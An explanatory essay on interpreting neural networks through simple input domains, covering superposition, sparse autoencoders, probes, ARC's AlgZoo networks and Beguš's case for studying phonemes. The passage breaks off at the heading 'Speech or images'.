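# Interpreting Neural Networks Through Simple Inputs: The Case for Phonemes and Other Toy Domains

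## Background: looking inside a network, and what a phoneme is

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network turns its inputs into its outputs. Most of the work now concerns large language models, which can take any text as input, and nobody has a complete list of what such a model ought to represent. Some researchers therefore begin with inputs that people already understand well, such as speech sounds, plain images or small sums. In *Local and non-local dependency learning and emergence of rule-like representations* (2020), the linguist Gašper Beguš makes that case for speech. To follow it, a reader needs to know a little about the inside of a neural network and the physics of speech.

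### What a trained network contains

A neural network is a long calculation on a list of numbers that represents an input, such as a sentence or a recording. Each unit in the first layer multiplies those numbers by its own weights, adds up the results and passes the total through a simple function. The next layer does the same with the first layer's results, and so on to the output. One common function, the ReLU, turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive totals unchanged. A unit's output for a given input is called its activation. A unit with weights 3 and −1 and inputs 0.5 and 2 gets a total of −0.5, so its activation after the ReLU is 0. If the second input drops to 1, the activation is 0.5.

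Training sets a network's weights. It starts from random values and changes them in small steps, each meant to slightly reduce the network's errors on example data. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) that developers design only this training process, and in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces. A large model has billions of unlabeled weights, so an engineer can print out every one and still not know which are involved in grammar.

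Generative networks have a similar problem with their inputs. They produce an image or a sound from a short list of numbers called latent variables. Beguš trained one that turns 100 latent variables into about one second of audio. The network's design doesn't determine what each variable will control, if anything, so the researcher has to find out by experiment.

Sharkey and colleagues describe recovering a network's computation as reverse engineering, in which researchers take the network apart, guess what each part does, and test the guesses. Single units are often a poor choice of part, though they seem the natural one, because the same unit can respond to unrelated things. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, give the example of a unit that responds to pictures of both cats and cars. Such units are common, especially in language models.

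So researchers mostly look for features instead. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, often as a direction among its activations, a fixed proportion in which several units rise or fall together. For example, "this text is in French" could be a feature. On French text, one unit might rise by two while another falls by one. The word has no settled definition. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, require that a feature both predict the property and causally affect what the model does. Bereska and Gavves require that it not break down into simpler independent factors, whether or not a person could name it. A pattern could pass one of these tests and fail the other, so whether someone has found a model's features can depend on the definition used.

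### Why single units are hard to read

One proposed reason why units respond to unrelated things is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has units by having features share units. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through a case with three features and two units. We can call the features French, dog and date, each with the value 1 when a text has that property and 0 when it does not. Each feature is represented by an arrow of length 1 in a plane whose axes are the activations of the two units, and the arrows are 120 degrees apart. French is (1, 0), dog is (−0.5, 0.87) and date is (−0.5, −0.87).

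The two activations are the sum of the arrows for the features the text contains. They can be negative because these units have no ReLU of their own. We read a feature back by multiplying each activation by the matching entry in that feature's arrow, adding the two products and applying a ReLU.

| The text contains | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | French, read back | Dog, read back | Date, read back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
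| none of them | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| French | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| dog | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| date | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| French and dog | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| all three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only one feature is present, the network recovers it exactly. Any two arrows have a dot product of −0.5, so each absent feature gets a false reading of −0.5, which the ReLU sets to zero. When two features are present, the network recovers each at half strength. When all three are present, the arrows cancel and the activations match those of a text with none of the features, so no method of reading the activations could tell the two cases apart.

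Unit 1 goes up for French and down by 0.5 for either dogs or dates. A researcher looking only at this unit can't tell whether −0.5 means a dog or a date, or whether 0 means that none of the three features is present or that all of them are. Each feature has a consistent arrow of its own, but neither unit corresponds to a single feature.

The arrangement works well when features are rare. If each property turns up independently in one text out of a hundred, about three texts in a hundred contain exactly one of the properties, and only about three in ten thousand contain two or more. Giving each unit its own feature would avoid the confusion but would lose the third feature altogether. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reports that small networks learn this triangle, and other regular shapes, through ordinary training. Each feature in the triangle gets two-thirds of a dimension, because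 three features share two units.

It is less certain whether large language models use superposition. Barez and colleagues still class it as a hypothesis in these models, and units that respond to several features do not prove it. Shi and colleagues give a counterexample in which two units store two features along perpendicular directions. Rotating both directions by 45 degrees makes each unit respond to both features, but the directions stay perpendicular, so the features do not interfere with each other.

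If features share units, researchers can try to separate them with a second network called a sparse autoencoder (SAE). It represents the activations as a combination of a few features from a large set, then reconstructs the original activations from that combination. Training penalises both reconstruction errors and the use of many features at once. In the example above, a successful SAE would represent (−0.5, 0.87) as "dog" at 1 and every other feature at 0.

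Success is easy to define in that example because the arrows were fixed in advance. They are the ground truth, a right answer known independently of the method being tested. Real language models come with no such list of true features, which Bereska and Gavves give as a reason SAEs are hard to evaluate. Researchers can at least measure how much an SAE loses. Sharkey and colleagues cite a test on GPT-4, a large language model from OpenAI, that replaced the model's activations with a reconstruction from an SAE with 16 million features. GPT-4 then predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of its computing power. This is a large loss, although the features the SAE did find may still be informative.

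### Probes, interventions and circuits

To use a probe, a researcher first chooses a property and then trains a simple classifier to predict it from the activations. For example, a researcher could record a language model's activations on several thousand words and train a probe to tell nouns from verbs. If the probe succeeds on words outside its training data, the activations probably contain that information. This does not show that the model uses it because, as Barez and colleagues explain, activations can carry leftovers from earlier processing that no later step uses. They also recommend retraining the probe on random labels as a control. If it does nearly as well on those, its original score may be due to the classifier's flexibility.

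A low probe score can also be misleading. Shi and colleagues consider two rare features that share a single unit, where one raises its activation and the other lowers it. A readout with a ReLU recovers both features almost perfectly, but the best linear probe, which can only scale and shift the activation, explains half of the variation in either feature, no matter how rare the features are.

To test whether a network uses a piece of information, a researcher intervenes by changing an internal value and observing the effect on the output. Bereska and Gavves illustrate this with a model that completes "Colosseum in" with "Rome" and "Eiffel Tower in" with "Paris". The researcher saves the activations from the Colosseum run, then overwrites one component's activation with the saved one partway through the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer changes from Paris to Rome, that component carries information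 about the location that the rest of the model uses. If the answer doesn't change, the result is harder to interpret, because another component may hold the same information.

Researchers can piece together a circuit by intervening on many components. A circuit is a set of connected components that carry out an identifiable computation. Barez and colleagues give the example of a pair of attention heads, which are components that move information between positions in a text. One head marks each word with the word before it. The other uses those marks to find what followed the current word last time, so a network that has read "Ada Lovelace" can predict "Lovelace" when it next reads "Ada".

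### Speech as a signal and as categories

A microphone records speech as a waveform, the rise and fall of air pressure over time. A computer stores the waveform as a row of numbers, commonly 16,000 per second, each of which means little by itself. Phoneticians, who study the physical side of speech, usually convert the waveform into a spectrogram. They cut the recording into short slices, measure how much energy each slice has at each frequency, and plot the result with time on the horizontal axis, frequency on the vertical axis, and darker shading for more energy.

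Vowels appear on a spectrogram as a few dark horizontal bands called formants, which are the resonances of the throat and mouth. The vocal cords produce a buzz made up of many frequencies, and the space above them strengthens some and damps others. Moving the tongue changes the shape of this space and shifts the formants. For an adult man, the two lowest formants are very roughly at 300 and 2,300 hertz in the vowel of "beat", and at 700 and 1,100 hertz in the first vowel of "father". These two frequencies largely identify a vowel. An [s] appears as a cloud of noise at high frequencies. A [p] is mostly a gap, because the lips are shut, followed by a short burst as they open.

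All these measurements vary continuously and differ from speaker to speaker and from one attempt to the next. Listeners still sort what they hear into a small number of categories. A phoneme is a category of speech sound that distinguishes words in a language. In English, /p/ and /b/ are separate phonemes because "pit" and "bit" are different words. Linguists describe phonemes with phonetic features, which are labels for properties of a sound, and many of these take just two values. They class /b/ as voiced and /p/ as voiceless, and they class /m/ as nasal, unlike /b/, because air escapes through the nose when a speaker makes an /m/. Phonetic features are part of a linguist's description, and experiments are needed to find out whether any of them correspond to features inside a network.

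One phoneme can cover physically different sounds, as "pit" and "spit" show. If you hold a hand in front of your mouth and say both words, you can feel a puff of air, called aspiration, after the p of "pit" and hardly any after the p of "spit". Phoneticians measure aspiration through voice onset time (VOT), the delay between the lips opening and the vocal cords starting to vibrate for the vowel. The delay is often 50 milliseconds or more in "pit" and nearer 10 or 20 in "spit". Linguists write the two sounds as [pʰ] and [p] and the phoneme as /p/, using square brackets for sounds as pronounced and slashes for phonemes.

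English speakers treat aspirated [pʰ] and unaspirated [p] as the same phoneme, /p/. Swapping them makes the accent sound odd but never produces a different word, so they are allophones, forms that a single phoneme takes in different contexts. According to Beguš, English voiceless stops (the sounds of p, t and k) are aspirated at the start of a word before a stressed vowel, except when an [s] comes first. In Hindi, the two kinds of p are separate phonemes, because aspiration alone distinguishes *pal*, "moment", from *phal*, "fruit".

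A learner could not get the English grouping from physical similarity alone. The p of "spit" has about the same VOT as the b of "bit", and English listeners tend to hear "bit" when the [s] is cut off a recording of "spit". To classify that sound as /p/, a learner has to take the preceding [s] into account.

For a word like "spit", a researcher can measure the delay, name the phoneme and state the rule that connects them without looking inside a network. Somebody who claims that a latent variable controls the [s] can test the claim by changing the variable and measuring the sound that comes out. Ordinary prose rarely allows such a direct check. But interpretability work on speech has lagged behind work on images and text, according to Lentz, Chrupała and colleagues (2025) in *Interpretability Techniques for Speech Models*. A network that produces one second of audio is also very different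 from a model that writes software or holds a conversation, so it is an open question whether starting from inputs like these helps people understand learned models in general.

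## What makes an input simple

Researchers describe both speech sounds and small sums as simple inputs, though for different reasons. Anyone can write out every pair of hours on a clock face, but nobody could write out every possible recording of "pit". The word "simple" runs together at least four properties:

- Someone can list every input.
- People know the process that generates the inputs.
- People have words for the parts of an input, and they developed those words without looking at any network.
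- A short rule gives the correct output.

### What each property is good for

If every possible input can be listed, a researcher can check a claim about a network on all of them. Modular addition, for example, is addition that wraps around like the hours on a clock, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. A 12-hour clock has only 144 pairs to add, and a computer can run a network on all of them almost instantly. Much longer lists are still usable. Bau Lab's *Mech Interp Puzzles*, a monthly series of small networks for readers to reverse-engineer, includes a network that counts the distinct symbols in a string of ten, with ten symbols to choose from. There are ten billion such strings, which is few enough to run through a small network. Handwritten digits have far too many possible images to check. A common format has 28 by 28 pixels, each with 256 possible shades of grey, so the number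 of possible images is about 1,900 digits long.

When researchers can't list every input, it helps to know where the inputs come from. A researcher who controls the source can generate new inputs that differ in only one respect, and can calculate how often each kind occurs. Researchers can do neither with ordinary text. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a post from ARC (the Alignment Research Center, which works on the theory of AI alignment), gives the example of how often people ask a chatbot for homework help rather than relationship advice, which researchers have to measure because they can't deduce it.

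An independent vocabulary lets a researcher make a prediction before looking inside the network. A phonetician can predict that some unit tracks voicing, play the network /p/ and /b/, and find that no unit does. Without such terms, a researcher often collects the inputs that activate a unit most strongly and then looks for a description that fits them. If the wording is loose enough, some description usually fits. But even a good vocabulary may not match the network's features. Bereska and Gavves point to images that a network misclassifies after changes too slight for people to notice. Some researchers take these as evidence that networks rely on patterns people have no words for.

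A short rule gives the right answer for every input and a first guess at what the network computes, though that guess can be wrong. *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability challenges* describes a puzzle in which Stephen Casper published a trained network and asked readers to find the rule behind its training labels. The solvers worked out how the network assigned labels but did not find Casper's rule, and they argued that the network had never learned it.

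The table scores four kinds of input, each on its usual task. For digits, the task is to name the digit, and for text, it is to predict the next word.

| | Can someone list every input? | Do people know the generating process? | Is there an independent vocabulary? | Does a short rule give the output? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phonemes | Yes as symbols, no as recordings | Largely: the physics of the mouth and throat, but not every speaker's habits | Yes: phonetic features | For some patterns, such as English aspiration; not for recognising a phoneme in a recording |
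| Handwritten digits | No | Partly: a hand moves a pen, but no formula covers how people write | Partly: strokes, loops and corners | No |
| Modular addition | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ordinary text | No | No | Partly: grammar covers form much better than content | No |

The last column depends on the task as much as on the input. If the task were counting letters, ordinary text would also get a "yes" there.

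A simple domain, or toy domain, is a restricted set of inputs whose structure people can describe independently of the network. Knowing how the inputs are generated, or having a good vocabulary for them, can be enough, so recorded speech sounds qualify although nobody can list them all. A complete list of inputs and a short rule describing them allow stricter checks on an interpretation of the network. A toy model is a network small enough to examine completely, whatever its inputs. Beguš's speech generator works in a simple domain but is far too big to be a toy model. A ten-weight network trained to predict share prices would be a toy model, even though share prices are not a simple domain.

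### Which network to study

What a researcher can learn from a simple domain also depends on the network. Researchers usually train a small network on the domain and study how it works inside. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) did this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, using small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, trained to pick the largest of several numbers. They used what they had learned about the mechanism to prove that each network's accuracy could not fall below a certain level, and few claims about the inside of a network have stronger support. The approach also worked on 151 networks trained from different random starting points.

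A complete account of one small network may not hold for another trained on the same task. A summary from IAIFI, an American institute for AI and physics, describes networks that learned modular addition in two different ways, and others that learned it in more complicated ways. Huang and Rajan (2026), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy Across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, found such differences among thousands of networks trained on memory and decision tasks, even among networks that performed equally well. Researchers therefore need to repeat a result from one toy model on several others before asking whether it holds in a large model.

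Researchers can also train a large network on a simple domain, as Beguš did with speech. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) does this with diffusion models, a type of network common in image generation. Such training can show whether a kind of network that people use will learn a known structure from examples, and it can also reveal a procedure that nobody specified. Taufeeque et al. (2026), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, examined a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The rules take a few sentences, but no short rule gives the best move. The network extends paths forward from the boxes and backward from the goals. When a path is blocked, negative values at the obstacle spread back along it and erase its last steps, which lets another path take over.

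A large network usually has too many weights for researchers to explain everything it does. A network trained on only a few syllables has little else to store, so it may use separate units for features that would have to share units in a network trained on all of English.

Another approach is to show simple stimuli to a network that learned from rich data. A researcher could take a speech recogniser trained on thousands of hours of conversation and play it a series of syllables ranging from "bit" to "pit", lengthening the voice onset time by five milliseconds at each step. If some activations jump at the point where English listeners start to hear "pit", the researcher has learned something about a system in actual use. But the network may handle isolated, artificial syllables differently from running speech, and, as with a probe, the jump alone doesn't prove that the network uses the information.

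The remaining option is to study one narrow behaviour of a large model on inputs from its normal range. One example, which Barez and colleagues include in their history of the field, is the circuit for "indirect object identification". A language model reads a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" and has to continue with "Mary". All the test sentences follow a template, so they are in effect a simple domain within ordinary text. Researchers can then use interventions to show that particular components produce this behaviour in this model. They can't use them to show what the same components do on other text, and a different template might involve other components.

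### A hard case: AlgZoo

Jacob Hilton's *AlgZoo* (2026) tests whether simple inputs are enough to make a network easy to explain. It collects tiny networks from ARC, with between 8 and 1,408 weights, each trained to follow a short rule. The ones ARC has studied longest find the "second argmax", the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. For 3, 7, 5 the answer is the third position, where the 5 is. ARC draws the numbers at random from a bell curve centred on zero. Nobody can list every sequence, but the inputs have the other three properties of simplicity: a known source, a plain vocabulary of numbers and positions, and a rule that a programmer can write in a line or two.

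The second-argmax networks in ARC's *AlgZoo* are recurrent. They read one number at a time and keep a running record in a few hidden units. At each step, every hidden unit computes a weighted sum of the new number and the previous values of all the hidden units, then applies a ReLU. After the last number, another set of weights turns the hidden units' values into one score per position, and the network's answer is the position with the highest score. With *d* hidden units and sequences of *n* numbers, the network has *d* + *d*² + *dn* weights.

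The smallest network that Hilton explains has two hidden units and reads two numbers, so it has 10 weights. Its task is to pick the second-largest number, which is the smaller one when there are only two. Hilton gives hand-chosen weights that always get this right. Once the network has read both numbers, one hidden unit computes the second minus the first, the other computes the first minus the second, and the ReLU sets the negative difference to zero. If the inputs are 2 and then 5, the units end at 3 and 0. The output weights convert these into a score of 3 for the first position and −3 for the second, so the network picks the 2.

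The trained network does nearly the same with slightly uneven weights. If each pair of numbers is a point in a plane, the plane divides into six wedges. Within each wedge, the difference between the two scores is the first number times one constant minus the second number times another. In four of the wedges, the sizes of the constants guarantee a correct answer. In the other two, the constants would have to be equal for the answer always to be correct, and they are equal to within about one part in 2,048. The network therefore fails only when the two numbers are almost tied, which happens for about one pair in 13,000, very close to the measured error rate.

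That calculation is an explanation in ARC's sense because it derives the network's accuracy from its mechanism. Running the network on many random pairs would also give the error rate, but would not explain it. ARC's *Competing with sampling* illustrates the difference with an example like this one. Suppose a network has a million possible inputs, a rough analysis of its weights suggests an average output of 0, and it outputs 1 on each of a hundred inputs that someone tries. Sampling would put the average at about 1. An estimator of ARC's kind would count those hundred outputs but keep its estimate of 0 for the rest, so it would put the average at 0.0001 until someone supplies a structural reason to expect more ones.

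ARC wants an alternative to sampling because it is interested in failures too rare to show up in samples. If a disaster requires three independent conditions, each with a chance of one in a million, its probability is one in 10¹⁸. Nobody could find that by running the model and waiting, but someone who understood the structure could estimate the probability of each condition separately and multiply. A network could meet ARC's standard and still be unreadable to people, because the explanation can be as long as the network itself, provided an algorithm can turn it into an estimate. A clear and correct description of what some units do could fall well short of that standard.

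ARC grades an estimate in two ways. One compares its error with that of random sampling for the same amount of computing. The other, "surprise accounting", measures how much the explanation still leaves to chance. A check that was equally likely to pass or fail counts as one bit. For the 10-weight network, ARC checked ten signs and four magnitudes (14 bits), made one comparison in each of four wedges (4 bits), and found a match to one part in 2,048 in each of the other two (11 bits each), for a total of 40 bits. Hilton thinks training plausibly had to determine about that many bits to produce so accurate a network, which would leave nothing unexplained, and he counts the network as fully understood.

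Going through wedges one by one does not scale, because their number grows exponentially with sequence length. The next network has four hidden units and 32 weights, reads three numbers, and is 98.5% accurate. ARC found approximate symmetries among its weights, which reduced the number of separate cases, and roughly matched the efficiency of sampling. Hilton says they "more-or-less" understand this network, but that this is less clear than for the smaller one.

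### Why the 432-weight network resisted

With 16 hidden units and sequences of ten numbers, the network has 432 weights and is right 95.3% of the time. It has too many cases to check even with the help of symmetries, so ARC looked for features instead, and some were easy to read. After rescaling, the units labelled 2 and 4 take almost no input from the other hidden units. At each step, unit 2 takes on the previous sum of the pair. Unit 4 takes the new number minus that sum, or zero if the result is negative. For 3, 7, 5 this gives:

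| Number read | Unit 2 | Unit 4 | Sum of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 7 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| 5 | 7 | 0 | 7 |

The sum is the largest number so far. Three more units build on this pair. One holds the largest number so far minus the latest number. The other two hold the same difference, but each leaves out one recent number when taking the maximum. Leaving a number out is useful because it lowers the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest number. For example, the maximum of 3, 7, 5 drops to 5 without the 7. Hilton describes a hand-built network that extends the idea to all ten positions, uses 22 hidden units and reaches 99%.

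The trained network has only 16 hidden units, so it must do something else, at least in part. Five of the units are readable, but they follow their descriptions only approximately, and the errors matter more as the units get more complicated. Most of the other 11 have dense connections to one another, and ARC could not match most of the trained units to units in the hand-built network. As a result, ARC could not calculate the network's accuracy from its partial description. Without any analysis, the obvious estimate is 10%, since there are ten positions. Sampling is hard to beat, because 10,000 random sequences would typically give the accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. Hilton challenged readers to match sampling by working from the weights, with results averaged over many slightly altered copies of the network so that a lucky guess wouldn't count.

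Some readers made progress in the comments on *AlgZoo*. One described four units with a formula based on the largest number so far, the second-largest so far, and how long ago the largest appeared. The formula accounted for 99.2% of the variation in the units' activations, though closer to 95% for some subsets. Another reader found that disabling almost any unit greatly reduced the network's accuracy, and that the network made no mistakes when the reader set all but the two largest numbers to zero. This suggests its mistakes come from smaller numbers that should not matter. But these readers learned much of this by watching the network run, and the challenge is to derive it from the weights.

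ARC's standard is severe, but the network would look unexplained under a looser one too. Bereska and Gavves describe the field's aim as a specification that might be as explicit as pseudocode, and ARC had no pseudocode for most of the hidden units. Gross and colleagues, who wanted proofs instead of estimates, also report that small errors without any pattern add up and get in the way.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) makes progress on a neighbouring problem. It presents a method that tracks a statistical summary of the activations from layer to layer and beats sampling on wide networks with random weights. Those networks are untrained, so the method doesn't have to deal with learned structure. They are also wide, which helps irregularities average out, so the contrast with AlgZoo's narrow networks isn't due to training alone. ARC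 concedes in its later post that it does not fully understand a single non-trivial example of finding structure in weights and using it to improve an estimate.

### When every input is visible

AlgZoo's difficulty could still be due to its endless supply of sequences. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) studies networks for which every input is visible at once. Each network draws a single picture. It takes a pixel's position as input and outputs that pixel's colour, so the finished picture is a complete record of the network's behaviour. Each hidden unit's activations across all the pixels also form a picture, and a researcher can look through these to see how the network builds up the image.

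Researchers compared two networks that draw the same skull. One came from Picbreeder, an experiment in which networks evolved step by step through an open-ended search, with no target image. The researchers trained the other in the ordinary way to copy its image. The hidden units of the evolved network were mostly orderly, and separate parts of the image were under separate control. In the trained network, several disconnected pieces represented one concept, and pieces that should have been independent affected one another. When the researchers varied individual weights, the evolved networks produced sensible variations on the image far more readily. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) describes the same contrast for a butterfly. The trained copy looks almost identical, but its activation patterns are lopsided and don't reflect the butterfly's visible structure.

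These are a few pictures from an unusual source, and the authors call the setting a toy domain. They don't claim that ordinary training must always produce such disorder. But the comparison holds the inputs and outputs fixed, so the difference in readability must come from how each network acquired its weights. Training pushes a network towards correct outputs, which a tangled calculation can produce as well as a tidy one. The simple domain makes it possible to check each claim about the calculation, even when the calculation is tangled. Anyone who doubts that units 2 and 4 of the 432-weight network track the largest number so far can feed in a few sequences and compare, because everyone agrees on what the largest number is. Being able to check such claims doesn't make the other units easier to read.

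## The argument for starting with phonemes

Beguš calls phonetic and phonological data "uniquely appropriate" for finding out what deep networks can and cannot learn. Beguš and Zhou (2021), in *Interpreting intermediate convolutional layers of generative CNNs trained on waveforms*, add further reasons, and in a conference talk with the same title Beguš and Zhou (2023) call spoken language "an ideal testing ground". Put together, their argument has six premises:

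1. Linguists have studied speech sounds for over a century, so researchers know many of the right answers before they look inside a network.
2. Speech is a continuous signal that listeners sort into discrete categories. A network trained on recordings has to do some sorting of its own, whereas text arrives already divided into letters.
3. Sound patterns range from easy to hard, starting with the aspiration in "pit" and going up to copying part of a word and learning whole words.
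4. A few hundred recordings are enough to train a network.
5. Researchers can measure a network's output with the tools they use on human speech, and compare it with what people do.
6. What researchers learn this way carries over to richer domains.

Beguš and Zhou commit least to the last premise. They say their technique is "scalable" to more complex training data, but this claim is about the technique, not about what other networks have learned.

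Speech gets less attention than images and text, but researchers who work on speech models now study phonetic properties more than any others, according to *What do Speech Foundation Models Learn?* (2025).

### Sounds without a fixed form

The right answer is harder to define for a phoneme than for an arithmetic problem. The tongue touches the roof of the mouth further forward for the k in "key" than for the k in "coo", and a child's formants are higher than a man's for the same vowel. *Using Shapley interactions to understand how models use structure* (2024) points out that researchers often can't assign a stretch of sound to a phoneme without hearing the sounds around it. A phoneme's exact duration is "undefined in practice" because the vocal tract moves continuously from one sound to the next.

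That study got its phoneme boundaries from a forced aligner, a program that uses its own acoustic model to match a transcript to a recording. Labels like these are only partly independent ground truth. If the aligner puts a boundary in the wrong place, a researcher may mistake the aligner's error for an error in the network under study.

How much this matters depends on the claim. For example, measuring the delay after the p in "spit" doesn't require knowing exactly where the vowel ends. Researchers can also synthesise test sounds whose contents they know. *Encoding of phonology in a recurrent neural model of grounded speech* (2017) used both synthetic sounds and aligned recordings to study a network that had learned to match spoken descriptions to pictures. Its lower layers represented phonemes independently of the neighbouring sounds, and the categories closely matched those of linguists.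 So a network can find a stable category in a variable signal, and researchers can look for the layer where it does so. The variability makes labelling harder, but it also gives the network a difficult problem to solve.

### Do people have phonemes in their heads?

Beguš's contrast between speech and text is fair for the inputs but less sharp inside the network, because a text model's activations are continuous too. *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Rhyme* (2025) also proposes that text models hold phonetic information about words.

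A bigger problem on the human side is that linguists disagree about whether people store phonemes at all. In generative phonology, a speaker stores one abstract /p/ with no aspiration specified, and a rule turns it into [pʰ] or [p]. *Generative Adversarial Phonology* (Beguš, 2020) contrasts this with exemplar models, in which speakers remember many instances of what they have heard. Speakers recognise and produce sounds by generalising over these memories, so they don't need a separate abstract /p/.

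If the exemplar theorists are right, people may not have a single /p/ in their minds, so a researcher who doesn't find one in a network can't count that as a failure. A weaker form of the premise still holds, because both camps accept that "pit" and "bit" are different words and that English speakers shorten the voicing delay after an [s]. Researchers can use those facts to check whether a network has learned the pattern, but not to determine how it should store it.

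Beguš does not take a side. His network learned the English aspiration pattern with no built-in grammar, which fits the exemplar view. But it compressed what it learned into latent variables that don't look like stored instances. It could hardly have stored the recordings directly, because the half of the system that produces sound never receives them, only feedback on its imitations.

### Patterns from easy to hard

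The aspiration rule links neighbouring sounds, while vowel harmony works at a distance. The Turkish plural ending is *-lar* in *dallar*, "branches", and *-ler* in *yerler*, "places", because its vowel has to match the vowel of the root, even with consonants in between. For reduplication, or copying, Beguš and Zhou give the example of a language that turns [para] into [papara]. There, [tara] would become [tatara] and [mura] would become [mumura], so memorising one prefix isn't enough to learn the pattern.

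Beguš and Zhou place copying above most other sound patterns on the Chomsky hierarchy, which ranks patterns by the kind of memory a machine needs to recognise them. A small fixed memory is enough for most sound patterns. Checking vowel harmony, for instance, only requires remembering whether the last vowel was made at the front or the back of the mouth. But checking that the second half of a string repeats the first requires memory that grows with the string, if the string can be any length. A stack, the next kind of memory up, doesn't work because it returns items in reverse order.

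But [papara] copies only one consonant and one vowel. A language with 20 consonants and 5 vowels has 100 such pairs, and a machine with a fixed memory could list them. Copying requires more than a fixed memory only when the copied part has no maximum length. Researchers can still test whether a network copies or memorises by leaving every copied form that begins with [m] out of the training data and checking whether the network can produce [mumura].

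A similar doubt applies to the claim that distant patterns are harder to learn than neighbouring ones. Beguš trained a network on invented words with prefixes. It broke vowel harmony, which required two vowels to agree, in about 23% of its prefixed outputs, but broke a rule about neighbouring sounds in only about 2%. He attributes the gap to distance. But the neighbouring-sound rule was effectively a ban, since no prefixed word in the training data contained a voiced stop or fricative, such as [b] or [z]. A ban might be easier to learn than agreement, whatever the distance, and Beguš grants that the acoustic cues for the two are hard to compare. On the other hand, 234 of the 270 recordings contained evidence for harmony and only 128 for the local rules, which should have favoured harmony. Distance is a plausible explanation, but the experiment doesn't separate its effect from that of the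 type of rule.

### How far 270 recordings go

The whole training set was those 270 recordings of one American woman reading the invented words in a soundproofed booth. The network nevertheless produced speech that Beguš could usually transcribe, including many words that were not in the training set, so it had not just memorised the recordings. He contrasts this with studies of syntax, where networks need enormous amounts of text. A small set is easy to produce, and a researcher can teach the same words to human volunteers in one sitting.

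A small, clean dataset removes much of what made speech interesting. If it has only one speaker, for example, the network doesn't have to learn to group a man's vowel with the same vowel spoken by a child.

The small set may also make the network look tidier. Here, a single latent variable out of 100 controlled whether a word had a prefix. Beguš's earlier network learned from 5,463 clips of TIMIT, a many-speaker collection, and had seven variables associated with [s], with no sharp cutoff between those seven and the rest. He suggests that less varied data leads a network to form discrete units faster. The comparison is imperfect because a prefix differs from an [s]. But Beguš and Zhou also report "more distributed" encoding in a deeper network trained on LibriSpeech, a larger collection. If small data sets produce neat variables, finding one is weak evidence about how a network trained on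 ordinary speech would store the same thing.

"Small" also refers only to the recordings. Training ran through the set about 25,000 times.

### Comparing a network with people

Because the network outputs sound, researchers can measure its aspiration in milliseconds and its formants in hertz, just as they would for a person. Beguš also taught the invented words to people. His analysis covers 333 online volunteers, who saw one Martian creature with a plain word and four creatures with the prefixed word, as if the prefix marked a plural. They then chose a plural for a new word. For *liro*, the options were *eliro*, which obeys vowel harmony, and *oliro*, which doesn't. The volunteers chose the harmonious form an estimated 58% to 69% of the time, while the network produced harmonious forms about 77% of the time.

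Beguš calls the comparison "necessarily superficial", although these figures look close. The volunteers already spoke English and went through the training once, while the network began with random noise and went through it thousands of times. The volunteers also only picked one of two written words, whereas the network had to produce the sound. The human experiment didn't test whether neighbouring patterns are easier than distant ones, so Beguš relies on earlier studies by other linguists for that half of the parallel.

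Measuring the network's outputs also takes judgment. Beguš transcribed them himself, and he had to decide which vowel each prefix contained while knowing which result would support his hypothesis. A second listener who didn't know the hypothesis would make the error rates more trustworthy.

The comparison with children has the same weakness, because similar mistakes can have different causes. Children learning English sometimes aspirate the p in words like "spit", and Beguš's earlier network did so in about 12% of the relevant outputs, but the network has no tongue or lips to control. Beguš thinks this could be an advantage. If a system without a mouth makes the same mistake as children, poor muscle control isn't the only possible cause. This use of the comparison is reasonable because it doesn't assume that children and networks learn in the same way.

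### Reading familiar labels into a network

A good vocabulary can mislead a researcher who already knows what to look for. To find the prefix variable, Beguš generated 500 outputs, marked whether each had a prefix, and calculated which latent variables best predicted his marks. Some variable always ranks first in such a calculation, so he tested the top one by changing its value. When he set it to −4.5, all 100 new outputs had a prefix, and at 4.5 only one did. That is strong evidence that the variable controls something about prefixed words.

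The experiment can't tell whether the network is responding to a prefix or to an initial vowel, because every word with a prefix in the training recordings starts with a vowel and every word without one starts with a consonant. A linguist will naturally describe it as a prefix. Adding some words that have no prefix but start with a vowel would help to separate the two.

Beguš is careful about this in places. In his earlier paper he describes the match between latent variables and phonetic features as gradual and imperfect, and notes that he did not test whether the network groups sounds into the larger classes that linguists use. Later work gives the familiar labels more support. In *Phone Segmentation and Recognition through Phonological Activation Mapping*, Bharadwaj, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that phonetic structure is already present in speech models trained without transcripts.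 They convert the activations for each short slice of sound into scores for properties such as voicing and nasality, then use simple methods to recognise and separate the sounds. Because these methods are simple, they are less likely to have created the structure themselves. But the researchers started with linguists' list of properties, so their results don't rule out that the models also use units that aren't on it.

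In *Interpretability*, a call for research proposals for the funder Open Philanthropy, Olah (2021) asks for methods that can discover algorithms nobody anticipated, without assumptions about what a network computes. Research that starts from phonemes can meet this requirement if the researcher runs the method without phonetic labels and uses them only afterwards to check the result. This keeps the researcher's expectations out of the method. A unit that matches no label is still hard to judge, because it could be a mistake by the method or a real feature that phoneticians have no word for.

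### Speech or images

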